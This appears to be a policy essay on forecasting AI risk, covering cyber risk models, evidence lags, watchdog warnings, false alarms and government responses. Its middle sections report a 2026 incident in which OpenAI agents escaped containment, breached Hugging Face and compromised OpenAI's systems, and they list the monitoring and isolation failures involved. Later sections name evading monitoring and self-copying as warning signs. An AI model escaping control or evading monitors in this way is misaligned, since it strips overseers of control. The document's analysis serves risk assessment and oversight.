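A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects in which each item has a probability that depends on the items leading to it. One item might be an AI system's skill at finding security flaws, another the quality of a hospital's defences, and a third whether damage exceeds a billion dollars. Analysts fill in the probabilities from tests, past incidents and expert judgement. Jackson and colleagues proposed such a network for deciding when AI-assisted cyberattacks become too dangerous to tolerate. It estimates the probability that the risk crosses a set threshold,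 beyond which a government might require an audit or a pause in deployment.

The network is useful when new evidence arrives. Suppose analysts see a 20 per cent chance that a new model can seriously help attackers. A test flags 80 per cent of the models that can and, by mistake, 10 per cent of the models that cannot. If the test flags the new model, the chance that it can help rises to

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 67 per cent

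The program then updates every item that depends on this one, including the probability of crossing the threshold. Analysts can also add a defence to the diagram and see how much difference it makes.

The number of probabilities grows quickly with the number of causes, however. An item with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, one for each combination, and an item with ten causes needs 1,024. Few experts could give sensible answers to that many questions. A standard network also cannot contain loops, so it has trouble representing an arms race in which attackers and defenders keep responding to each other.

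The two methods overlap. SaferAI draws each of its attack scenarios as a small Bayesian network, in which the chance of completing a step depends on having completed the one before. The methods differ more in the questions they suit. An insurer who wants to know the likely annual damage from ransomware would choose scenarios, while a regulator who wants to know whether a model has crossed a legal limit might prefer a larger network that includes defences. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought the field should expect to need several models, because a single model built to answer both questions could distort the answers.

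### SaferAI's cyber models

SaferAI has published the most detailed application of the scenario method to AI. Its nine risk models cover attacks ranging from fake invoices sent by an amateur to the theft of secrets by a state's best hackers. For each model, the analysts used the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue to divide the attack into steps.

One model covers criminal groups of about ten people who break into small and medium-sized companies, steal their data, encrypt their files and demand a ransom. Murray and colleagues estimate that, without AI, ten such groups each make 200 attempts a year, that 6.4 per cent succeed, and that each success costs the victim about $0.8 million. The total is $102 million a year. They calculate the 6.4 per cent by multiplying the chances of completing each step of an attack. For the last step, encrypting the files and disabling the backups, they chose 80 per cent,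 partly because an industry source reported that 58 per cent of backups already fail during recovery.

Many of these figures rest on poor data, since criminals don't publish their failures and victims often keep quiet. Two security companies, for example, published average ransom payments that differed about fivefold, though the averages covered different periods. Murray and colleagues therefore checked whether their result implied a realistic income for the criminals. It implied about $210,000 in ransom per gang member before costs, which seemed plausible. If all ransomware criminals earned about that much, total ransoms would be about $600 million a year, fairly close to an outside estimate of $813 million for 2024.

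The analysts used two tests to estimate the effect of AI. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real flaws that companies had paid people to find. The analysts first asked what would happen if criminals had unrestricted use of the best AI systems of October 2025, and then what would happen if AI could solve every problem on both tests.

AI at the October 2025 level raised the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest proportional increase was in phishing by amateurs, because AI already writes convincing personal emails. The estimates fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies. Jackson and colleagues summarise the effects as systematic across attack types, but these results are less uniform than that. Estimates rose again when the analysts assumed that AI could solve all the test problems. Neither beginners nor experts consistently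 gained more from AI.

The two falls in estimated risk probably don't reflect a real reduction. Human experts had time for only one of the nine models, the one about ransomware against smaller companies. For the other eight, the analysts asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five cybersecurity experts. These simulated experts sometimes argued that AI tools would hinder skilled hackers. They also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the averages for purely mathematical reasons.

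The analysts compared people and simulated experts on the one risk model both had worked on. Their probability estimates differed by 6 per cent on average. But the simulated experts often gave much lower figures, by up to 70 per cent, for quantities such as the number of attackers, and the human experts' estimate of the increase in total damage could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. Jackson and colleagues also point out that it is circular to ask AI systems to judge how dangerous AI systems are, which will matter more if future systems have some reason to give a reassuring answer.

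For ransomware against smaller companies, the simulated experts' estimates of annual damage with 2025 AI ran from about $9 million at the 5th percentile to $1.7 billion at the 95th. The upper figure is nearly 200 times the lower one, even though these experts were less uncertain than the human ones. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They think the models are more useful for comparisons, such as which steps of an attack AI helps with most. Even these comparisons need updating, because AI systems have improved a lot since October 2025.

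### Which measurement would help most

An invented example shows how a watchdog could use such a model to decide what to measure. Suppose ten criminal groups each attack a hospital system twice a year, 5 per cent of the attacks succeed, and each success does $50 million of harm. The expected harm is

10 × 2 × 0.05 × $50 million = $50 million a year

Now the groups start using AI. Each makes three attempts a year, and 8 per cent succeed:

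10 × 3 × 0.08 × $50 million = $120 million a year

AI has multiplied the number of attempted attacks by 1.5 and their success rate by 1.6, so it has multiplied the harm by 2.4. The two changes contribute about equally, so a defence that only made attacks less frequent would address about half the problem.

The experts disagree about all four factors, but about some more than others. The table shows how the total changes when one factor varies across the experts' range and the other three stay at their best estimates.

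| Factor | Best estimate | Experts' range | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 10 | 9 to 12 | $108–144 million |
| Attempts per group | 3 | 2.5 to 3.5 | $100–140 million |
| Chance of success | 8% | 6% to 20% | $90–300 million |
| Harm per success | $50 million | $40–65 million | $96–156 million |

The watchdog should therefore spend its money on measuring the chance of success. The total would be $54 million if every factor were at its lowest estimate and $546 million if every factor were at its highest. Learning the exact chance of success would narrow this range to $72–218 million, while learning the exact harm per success would narrow it only to $68–420 million. Because the factors are multiplied together, the range narrows most when the watchdog measures the factor with the largest ratio of highest to lowest estimate. That ratio is more than three for the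 chance of success and less than two for every other factor.

Professional testers could measure the success rate by attacking copies of hospital networks with the same AI system as the criminals. The trial would have to be fairly large. If 8 attacks in 100 succeeded, the true rate could still plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 15 per cent. If 32 in 400 succeeded, the plausible range would be about 6 to 11 per cent, and the estimate of annual harm would narrow from $90–300 million to roughly $90–165 million. It would be cheaper to find out first which step of the attack the experts disagree about and test only that step. The result would still need some adjustment, because the testers are not criminals and a copied network has no worried staff watching it.

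The success rate was also the most uncertain factor in SaferAI's model of ransomware against smaller companies. Its 95th percentile was about 34 times its 5th, compared with 16 times for the number of groups and eight times for the number of attempts. But across all nine models, no single factor accounted for most of the uncertainty, so a watchdog would have to repeat this comparison for each kind of attack.

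The $50 million average may also leave out the worst cases, and no trial of this kind would fix that. If one success in a thousand did $20 billion of damage, perhaps by shutting down hospitals across a country, the average would rise by $20 million and the annual figure would rise from $120 million to $168 million. At 2.4 successes a year, such an event would happen about once in 400 years, so ten years of records would almost certainly not include one. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method handles such extremes badly because it relies on experts' estimates of averages. They suggest modelling extreme events separately, and note that some officials would rather know the chance that damage exceeds a certain amount.

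### Checking estimates when the worst has never happened

Most models of catastrophe risk also predict smaller events on the way to the catastrophe. These predictions can be tested, whereas catastrophe probabilities have no past cases to test them against, which is partly why critics call them uninformative. In the invented example, an 8 per cent success rate implies 2.4 successful attacks a year and 20 per cent implies six. Over three years that makes about seven successes or 18, so the count would usually show which rate was closer. If the watchdog had published a prediction of seven and then counted 17, it would have to raise its estimate and give more weight next time to the experts who had said 20 per cent. Passing this test would show that the model is right about ordinary attacks, but not that it is right about the one-in-a-thousand catastrophe.

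Near misses can provide evidence about the later steps of an attack, which attackers seldom reach. Suppose investigators record 60 attacks in which intruders got into a hospital's network. The intruders reached the backups in 15 of them and destroyed the backups in three. The investigators can estimate the chance of passing each stage, even though no hospital had to close. The OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face could go into a similar record for loss of control, as a case in which isolation failed but people regained control. Workshop participants told Jackson and colleagues that few near misses are well documented. A rise in the count may also mean only that companies have started to report more, so investigators need to know how hard each company looked for incidents as well as how many it found.

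Comparing independent models is another way to check a risk estimate. Weather forecasters run several models and give more weight to those with better records, which produces more reliable probabilities than weighting them equally. AI risk forecasters could not yet calculate such weights for catastrophes, but they could still compare models. If two teams reach similar answers from different assumptions, readers have more reason to believe both. If the answers differ widely, the teams can swap assumptions one at a time until they find the one responsible. Comparison helps little if both teams questioned the same experts or relied on the same tests, because they could share the same mistake.

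A team can also test its own model by changing the uncertain inputs and checking whether the conclusion changes. If a recommendation changes when the success rate moves from 8 to 9 per cent, nobody should rely on it. The team should keep a list of its assumptions, with the evidence for each, so that it knows what to revise when a much more capable AI system appears or criminals adopt a new method. Workshop participants preferred revising after such events to revising on a fixed yearly schedule.

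How much checking an estimate needs depends on what people will do with it. A hospital can act on two models that give different totals for the damage if both rank its possible defences in the same order. But suppose a government wants to ban any AI system likely to cause more than $500 million in damage a year. If one model estimates $100 million a year and the other $1 billion, the government cannot use either figure until it knows which is closer to the truth.

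## Issuing warnings in time

If a government waits for two risk models to agree, an accident may settle the question first. The UN Panel calls this problem the evidence dilemma. Its July 2026 report explains that policymakers need evidence to make important decisions about AI, but the evidence lags behind the technology and may arrive too late to help. Bengio's team, which used the same term in the January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, pointed out that measures adopted early, on thin evidence, may prove ineffective or unnecessary.

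The Panel gives several reasons for the lag. Developers see a new model first, design most of the safety tests and choose most of the results that officials receive. Tests also become less useful as models improve. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written to be hard for general-purpose models, the top score rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. Once the best models get nearly everything right on a test, their scores are too close to show which is more capable. Methods for testing agents are the least developed, because agents carry out long tasks without direct oversight, and several of them together may collude or interfere with one another.

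The Panel considers the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". The responses it lists include testing agents on real work in realistic environments, examining what happens inside models, and monitoring models after release with incident databases like those of the OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. These would shorten the lag, but examining models and monitoring them after release depend largely on access and data that developers control. None of the responses can supply evidence about a kind of accident that has not happened yet. By the Panel's own account, some of the science will come late, although António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, greeted the report by saying "the science is here", according to UN News' *'The science is here': UN chief welcomes first global AI assessment* (2026).

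### How often to publish

A watchdog body can reduce its own share of the delay by publishing more often. By the Panel's figure, the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months, which gives a rough idea of how quickly each kind of publication goes out of date.

| Publication | Example | Growth in task length over the interval | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment every five to seven years | IPCC | Too large to mean anything | Slow-moving science that governments must accept |
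| Yearly report | UN Panel, *International AI Safety Report* | 3.3 to 8 times | The whole field, including its disagreements |
| Interim update after six months | Supplements to a yearly report | 1.8 to 2.8 times | The few findings that have changed |
| Brief ten weeks after an incident | UN Panel, September 2026 | 1.3 to 1.5 times | One event and its causes |

In the autumn of 2025, Bengio's team decided that the field was moving too fast for one report a year. It published a short interim update on capabilities in October and another on safeguards in November, between the full editions of January 2025 and February 2026.

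Frequent publication leaves reviewers less time, and a body that revises its findings every few months gives critics more contradictions to quote. Officials also won't read a long report every quarter. The yearly report could therefore number its main findings, and each update could list only those that had changed and explain why.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI plans to combine annual reports with publications between them. It has promised to update the July report during the year and to issue briefs on fast-moving subjects. The Panel says its next annual report will inform the second Global Dialogue, which governments will hold in New York in May 2027. A fixed meeting guarantees the Panel an audience, but a finding that is ready in June 2027 shouldn't have to wait for the next meeting, and the Panel can publish it in a brief.

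### The Hugging Face breach and the UN brief

The first brief came after OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face. The main attack ran from 11 to 13 July 2026. OpenAI did not notice it for days, and the FBI became involved, according to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026). Hugging Face reported the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its agents were responsible, according to a timeline in *'Warning shots' for AI* by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that ranks loss of control as the world's most pressing problem.

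The OECD's entry, dated 25 July, was quick but inaccurate. Its AI-generated summary described a single agent, but the outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research later found that about 700 had taken part. Their account, the first thorough one, appeared in late August. The Panel's brief followed on 21 September, ten weeks after the attack and less than four weeks after the investigators' account.

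The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes a longer episode than the three days in July. It began in May, during both training and evaluations, and the agents compromised parts of OpenAI's systems as well as Hugging Face's. No human directed the individual steps. In a passage that Common Dreams quotes, the Panel lists failures in "network isolation, credential handling, monitoring, and response", and concludes that developers need several layers of safeguards.

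The Panel drew its facts from the two companies' disclosures, the outside investigation and earlier research, so none of them was new. It added an interpretation by 40 experts, including Chinese, Russian and American scientists, whose findings no UN office could review or change. They judged that all three of Bengio's conditions for loss of control had been present. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) also concludes that a failure that begins in one company can now spread across borders, so governments may need to treat AI safety as part of their common security and not only as a matter for company boards.

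The Panel declined to predict a severe loss of control or to estimate its probability or timing, as the IPCC's rules would advise for a process that experts barely understand. It also refused to treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. It separated what the incident showed from what might follow with more capable agents, so a reader could accept the first and doubt the second. Its mandate barred it from making recommendations, so it reviewed methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options. A minister who read the brief would have learned what went wrong and what other industries do, but not which measure to pay for first.

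On the same day, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a declaration, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). News agencies, including dpa-AFX, reported that 22 countries had adopted it. But according to the Finnish press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the signatories were 22 leaders from 20 countries, including both the president and the prime minister of Finland.

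The leaders wanted mandatory testing before deployment, independent assessment, and enough access for qualified evaluators to judge the risks. They also wanted governments to coordinate their standards and report serious incidents jointly. According to SBS's *20개국 "AI를 인간 통제하에" 선언…양대산맥 미·중은 빠져*, they did not ask companies to slow down or stop, and neither the United States nor China joined them. Stubb told Politico he would prefer a new UN agency similar to the IAEA but wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because it involved the UN.

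The incident itself, as the companies and the investigators had already described it, probably did more than the Panel's brief to persuade the leaders of 20 countries behind the declaration. The declaration refers to AI systems getting around testing safeguards, but it came out on the same day as the brief, so the leaders must have agreed on the text beforehand. Politicians had been reacting for weeks. 80,000 Hours lists questions from Congress, an industry pledge, disclosures by two other developers and a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence. The brief may matter more later, when governments negotiating over a new institution need an account of the incident that did not come from OpenAI.

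### The dispute over tone

Panel members also used the week of the launch to criticise apocalyptic language. Joëlle Barral's remark about "investing in fear" replied to a former Anthropic employee's warning. An engineer who had left Google DeepMind in July had said it might already be too late to save humanity. The Straits Times reported that Maria Ressa complained that people had long talked as if AI would either kill everyone or not matter, and warned against turning the subject into "ideology". Bengio asked scientists to separate what they know from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", since experts still disagree about the latter.

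Some researchers think the public needs to hear the extrapolation stated bluntly. Earlier that month Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, had put the chance that AI could kill all humans at more than 10 per cent. Manx Radio reported that he also said the risk from present models was low. He was worried about future systems that would help build more powerful successors. He wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'*.

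Climate science provides the best evidence that restraint can mislead. In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Keynyn Brysse and colleagues found that scientists had underestimated several important effects of warming. They suggested that professional norms were partly responsible, because a scientist who sounds dramatic risks more criticism than one who sounds cautious. A body that reports only what its members have observed would make the same mistake with AI if nobody has observed the worst outcomes.

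Blunt language also got attention. Within days of Hubinger's remarks, Darren Jones, a former British minister, cited them in a letter to the prime minister, Guterres and the head of the OECD that asked for a treaty on superintelligence. But this shows only that a frightening number gets attention, and it would have got just as much if it had been wrong.

The two sides are closer than they sounded. Bengio asked for a discussion that included "the severity of the risks", and Hubinger made clear that today's models were not the problem. The Panel itself used strong language. In July, Ressa said in the press release of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) that the risks to "our species" were too high, and in September the Panel declared that the traditional model of safeguarding was "unravelling". That claim is harder to check than Hubinger's 10 per cent, because nobody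 has said what an intact safeguarding model would look like. The Panel would have lost little by adding the range of its members' own estimates, marked as opinion.

### The EU panel's alerts

Article 90 of the AI Act lets members of the EU's scientific panel formally raise an alarm by sending a "qualified alert".

They may do so when they have reason to suspect either that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at the level of the whole Union, or that a model meets the law's conditions for "systemic risk", which would place heavier duties on its developer. These conditions concern how capable the model is, and the law presumes that a model meets them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

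The alert goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for such models. The experts must describe the facts, give their reasons and name a contact at the developer. The Commission then informs a board of representatives from the member states and may use its powers to investigate. It can also require the developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Because the law uses the word "may", the Commission could also choose not to act on the alert.

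The experts appear not to have used this power yet. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, which covers the panel's work up to 23 November 2026, mentions the alerting role but no alert. The panel could still have issued one privately, because Article 90 does not require anyone to publish alerts.

The panel has influenced the response to the 2026 incidents less formally. The Commission appointed the panel's members in June, and they held a special meeting on 9 October, almost three months after the attack on Hugging Face. They have since contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The office asked both companies about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, including whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed as a result. The answer about the EU could matter for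 an alert, since the first trigger requires a risk at Union level.

The alert is well designed in that it tolerates occasional mistakes by the experts. "Reason to suspect" is a low standard of proof, and a request for documents is a fairly undemanding response. The alert's weakness is that the Commission could ignore it without the public knowing, because the experts have a duty of confidentiality.

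### The British letter

Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the two directors of Britain's AI Security Institute, wrote a four-page letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, dated 29 November 2026. Burnham had it published the next day. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), they told him they believed, though they remained "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

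Their main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. They thought this prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months", because companies increasingly use their models to build the next ones. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which summarises Politico's account, reports their further warning that signs of self-improvement might appear only once the process had begun. This is the most acute form of the evidence dilemma, because a watchdog that waited for those signs could only report that self-improvement was already under way.

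Burnham responded at once. He quoted the letter to a committee of MPs and announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He also promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he wants a "Manchester Compact" based on four principles:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
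- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks;
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The institute will publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

The warning was better received than that of Franck's committee, but most of the response consists of meetings and requests. Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluations. He announced no law obliging them to accept it, and the one bill he mentioned deals with cyber security in essential services. The lack of a law matters because the institute depends on developers' consent. According to Manx Radio, the *Financial Times* had reported in September that Anthropic declined to let the institute test the latest Claude model before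 release. Burnham said that the world could not wait for the G20 summit of November 2027, yet that is when he hopes leaders will sign the compact.

The letter also arrived at a favourable moment. A cyberattack had just disrupted Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, and Burnham thought its speed and nature pointed to AI tools, though investigators had not established the cause. On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to make it safer, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. Nobody has shown that the letter influenced that decision. The American president, whose government has more power over Anthropic than Burnham's does, has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

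### False alarms

A body that warns early will often be wrong, and the arithmetic is worse than most people expect. Suppose a serious AI event has a 2 per cent chance of happening in any year. A watchdog's alarm sounds in 80 per cent of the years in which such an event is coming, and in 10 per cent of quiet years. Over a thousand such years, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
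| Serious event | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Quiet year | 98 | 882 | 980 |

The alarm sounds 114 times and is right 16 times:

(0.02 × 0.8) / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.1) = 0.016 / 0.114 = 14 per cent

Six in seven alarms are false, even though the watchdog is fairly good at its job, because quiet years are much more common than years with a serious event. The alarms are still informative, because the chance of a serious event is 14 per cent when one sounds, compared with 2 per cent overall and about 0.5 per cent when none does.

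Whether the alarm is worth having depends on the cost of responding. Suppose the event would do $100 billion of damage and a prompt response would prevent half of it. Because 14 per cent of alarms are correct, responding to one saves $7 billion on average. Responding in a year without an alarm saves about $0.2 billion. The alarm is therefore useful if a response costs between $0.2 billion and $7 billion. A cheaper response is worth making every year, and a more expensive one is never worth making. If the response costs $2 billion, a government that acts on every alarm spends $228 billion over the thousand years, including its responses to 98 false alarms, and avoids $800 billion of damage.

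This calculation assumes that people keep listening to warnings. In 1976 a new strain of swine flu killed an American soldier, and officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people, but the pandemic never came, and the vaccine caused about one extra case of a paralysing nerve disorder for every 100,000 people vaccinated. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the decision for the government, criticised officials for deciding to use the vaccine at the same time as they decided to make it, when they could have stored it and waited for a second outbreak.

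The same approach would suit AI. A first alarm could trigger only minor steps, such as a demand for records or extra monitoring, while a second group checked it. If the second group was equally accurate and made its mistakes independently, alarms confirmed by both groups would be right 57 per cent of the time, and false alarms would fall from 98 to about 10 in a thousand years. However, the two groups together would miss about seven of the 20 real events, while the first group alone would miss four. Independence would also be hard to achieve. For example, the UN Panel's agreement with METR is not independent confirmation, because the Panel's brief relied on METR's investigation.

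The watchdog should also decide in advance what will trigger a warning. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes borrowing a method called "indications and warning" from intelligence agencies. Analysts list the signs they would expect before an attack, such as troops moving to a border, and then watch for them. For AI, the list might include agents that evade a new kind of monitoring or copy themselves to outside computers. An agreed list makes it harder for the watchdog to issue a warning merely because the news is frightening, or to withhold one because a donor is nervous.

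The figures in this example are invented, and no one knows the true ones for AI. The yearly chance matters most. Someone who puts it at 0.2 per cent would expect the same alarm to be right less than 2 per cent of the time, while someone who puts it at 10 per cent would expect it to be right almost half the time. People who see AI as normal technology and people who fear loss of control can therefore trust the watchdog's competence equally and still disagree about whether to act on the same warning.

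### What makes governments act

Ozone depletion is the best-known case of governments acting on a scientific warning. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but binding international limits took another nine years.

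Those limits did not result from better estimates. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences forecast an eventual ozone loss of about 7 per cent. Its forecast rose to 16.5 per cent in 1979, then fell to 5 to 9 per cent in 1982 and 2 to 4 per cent in 1984. A minister who followed these figures could have concluded that the alarm was false. In May 1985, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by a third or more, which no model had predicted. A NASA satellite had recorded the same low values, but its software had flagged them as probable errors, and scientists were still checking them.

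In 1986 NASA, the World Meteorological Organization and several other agencies published a joint assessment of the ozone layer by about 150 scientists, so negotiators had one account instead of several competing national ones. Although the assessment did not explain the ozone hole over Antarctica, governments agreed in Montreal in September 1987 to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. In March 1988 another panel of scientists reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere. Within two weeks DuPont, the largest producer, announced that it would stop making CFCs, and in 1990 governments agreed to phase them out.

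The scientists had several advantages that had little to do with how they wrote. Few companies made CFCs, and the largest expected to sell the substitutes. The ozone hole was easy to show on a map. The warning also implied a specific action, and the treaty required governments to review the limits at least every four years in light of new assessments. Separate panels, which included industry engineers, told governments which uses of CFCs could end and how soon.

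A warning about pandemics had few of these advantages. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an independent watchdog that the World Health Organization and the World Bank set up in 2018, published its first annual report in September 2019. It warned of a fast-moving respiratory virus that could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5 per cent of the world economy. It also criticised governments for a "cycle of panic and neglect". Most countries were unprepared when Covid-19 appeared about three months later. The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused almost 15 million extra deaths in 2020 and 2021.

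The board had identified the right kind of danger, and three months would have been too short to build laboratories or train staff. But many experts had given similar warnings for years. Governments would have had to spend money immediately to prepare for an outbreak that no one could date, and no treaty obliged them to meet and respond to the report. Nothing visible had happened that autumn to make a health minister put the report ahead of other business.

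Warnings about AI resemble the ozone case in some ways. Few companies train frontier models, and the Hugging Face breach gave politicians an actual event to respond to, as the hole over Antarctica did. But no frontier developer has a safer substitute that it expects to sell at a profit, and scientists disagree about the remedy. Governments could arrange in advance to meet when a warning comes. Guterres highlighted the call in the declaration of 21 September for an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Governments would first have to agree on the thresholds, and the two countries whose companies are likely to cross them have not signed the declaration.
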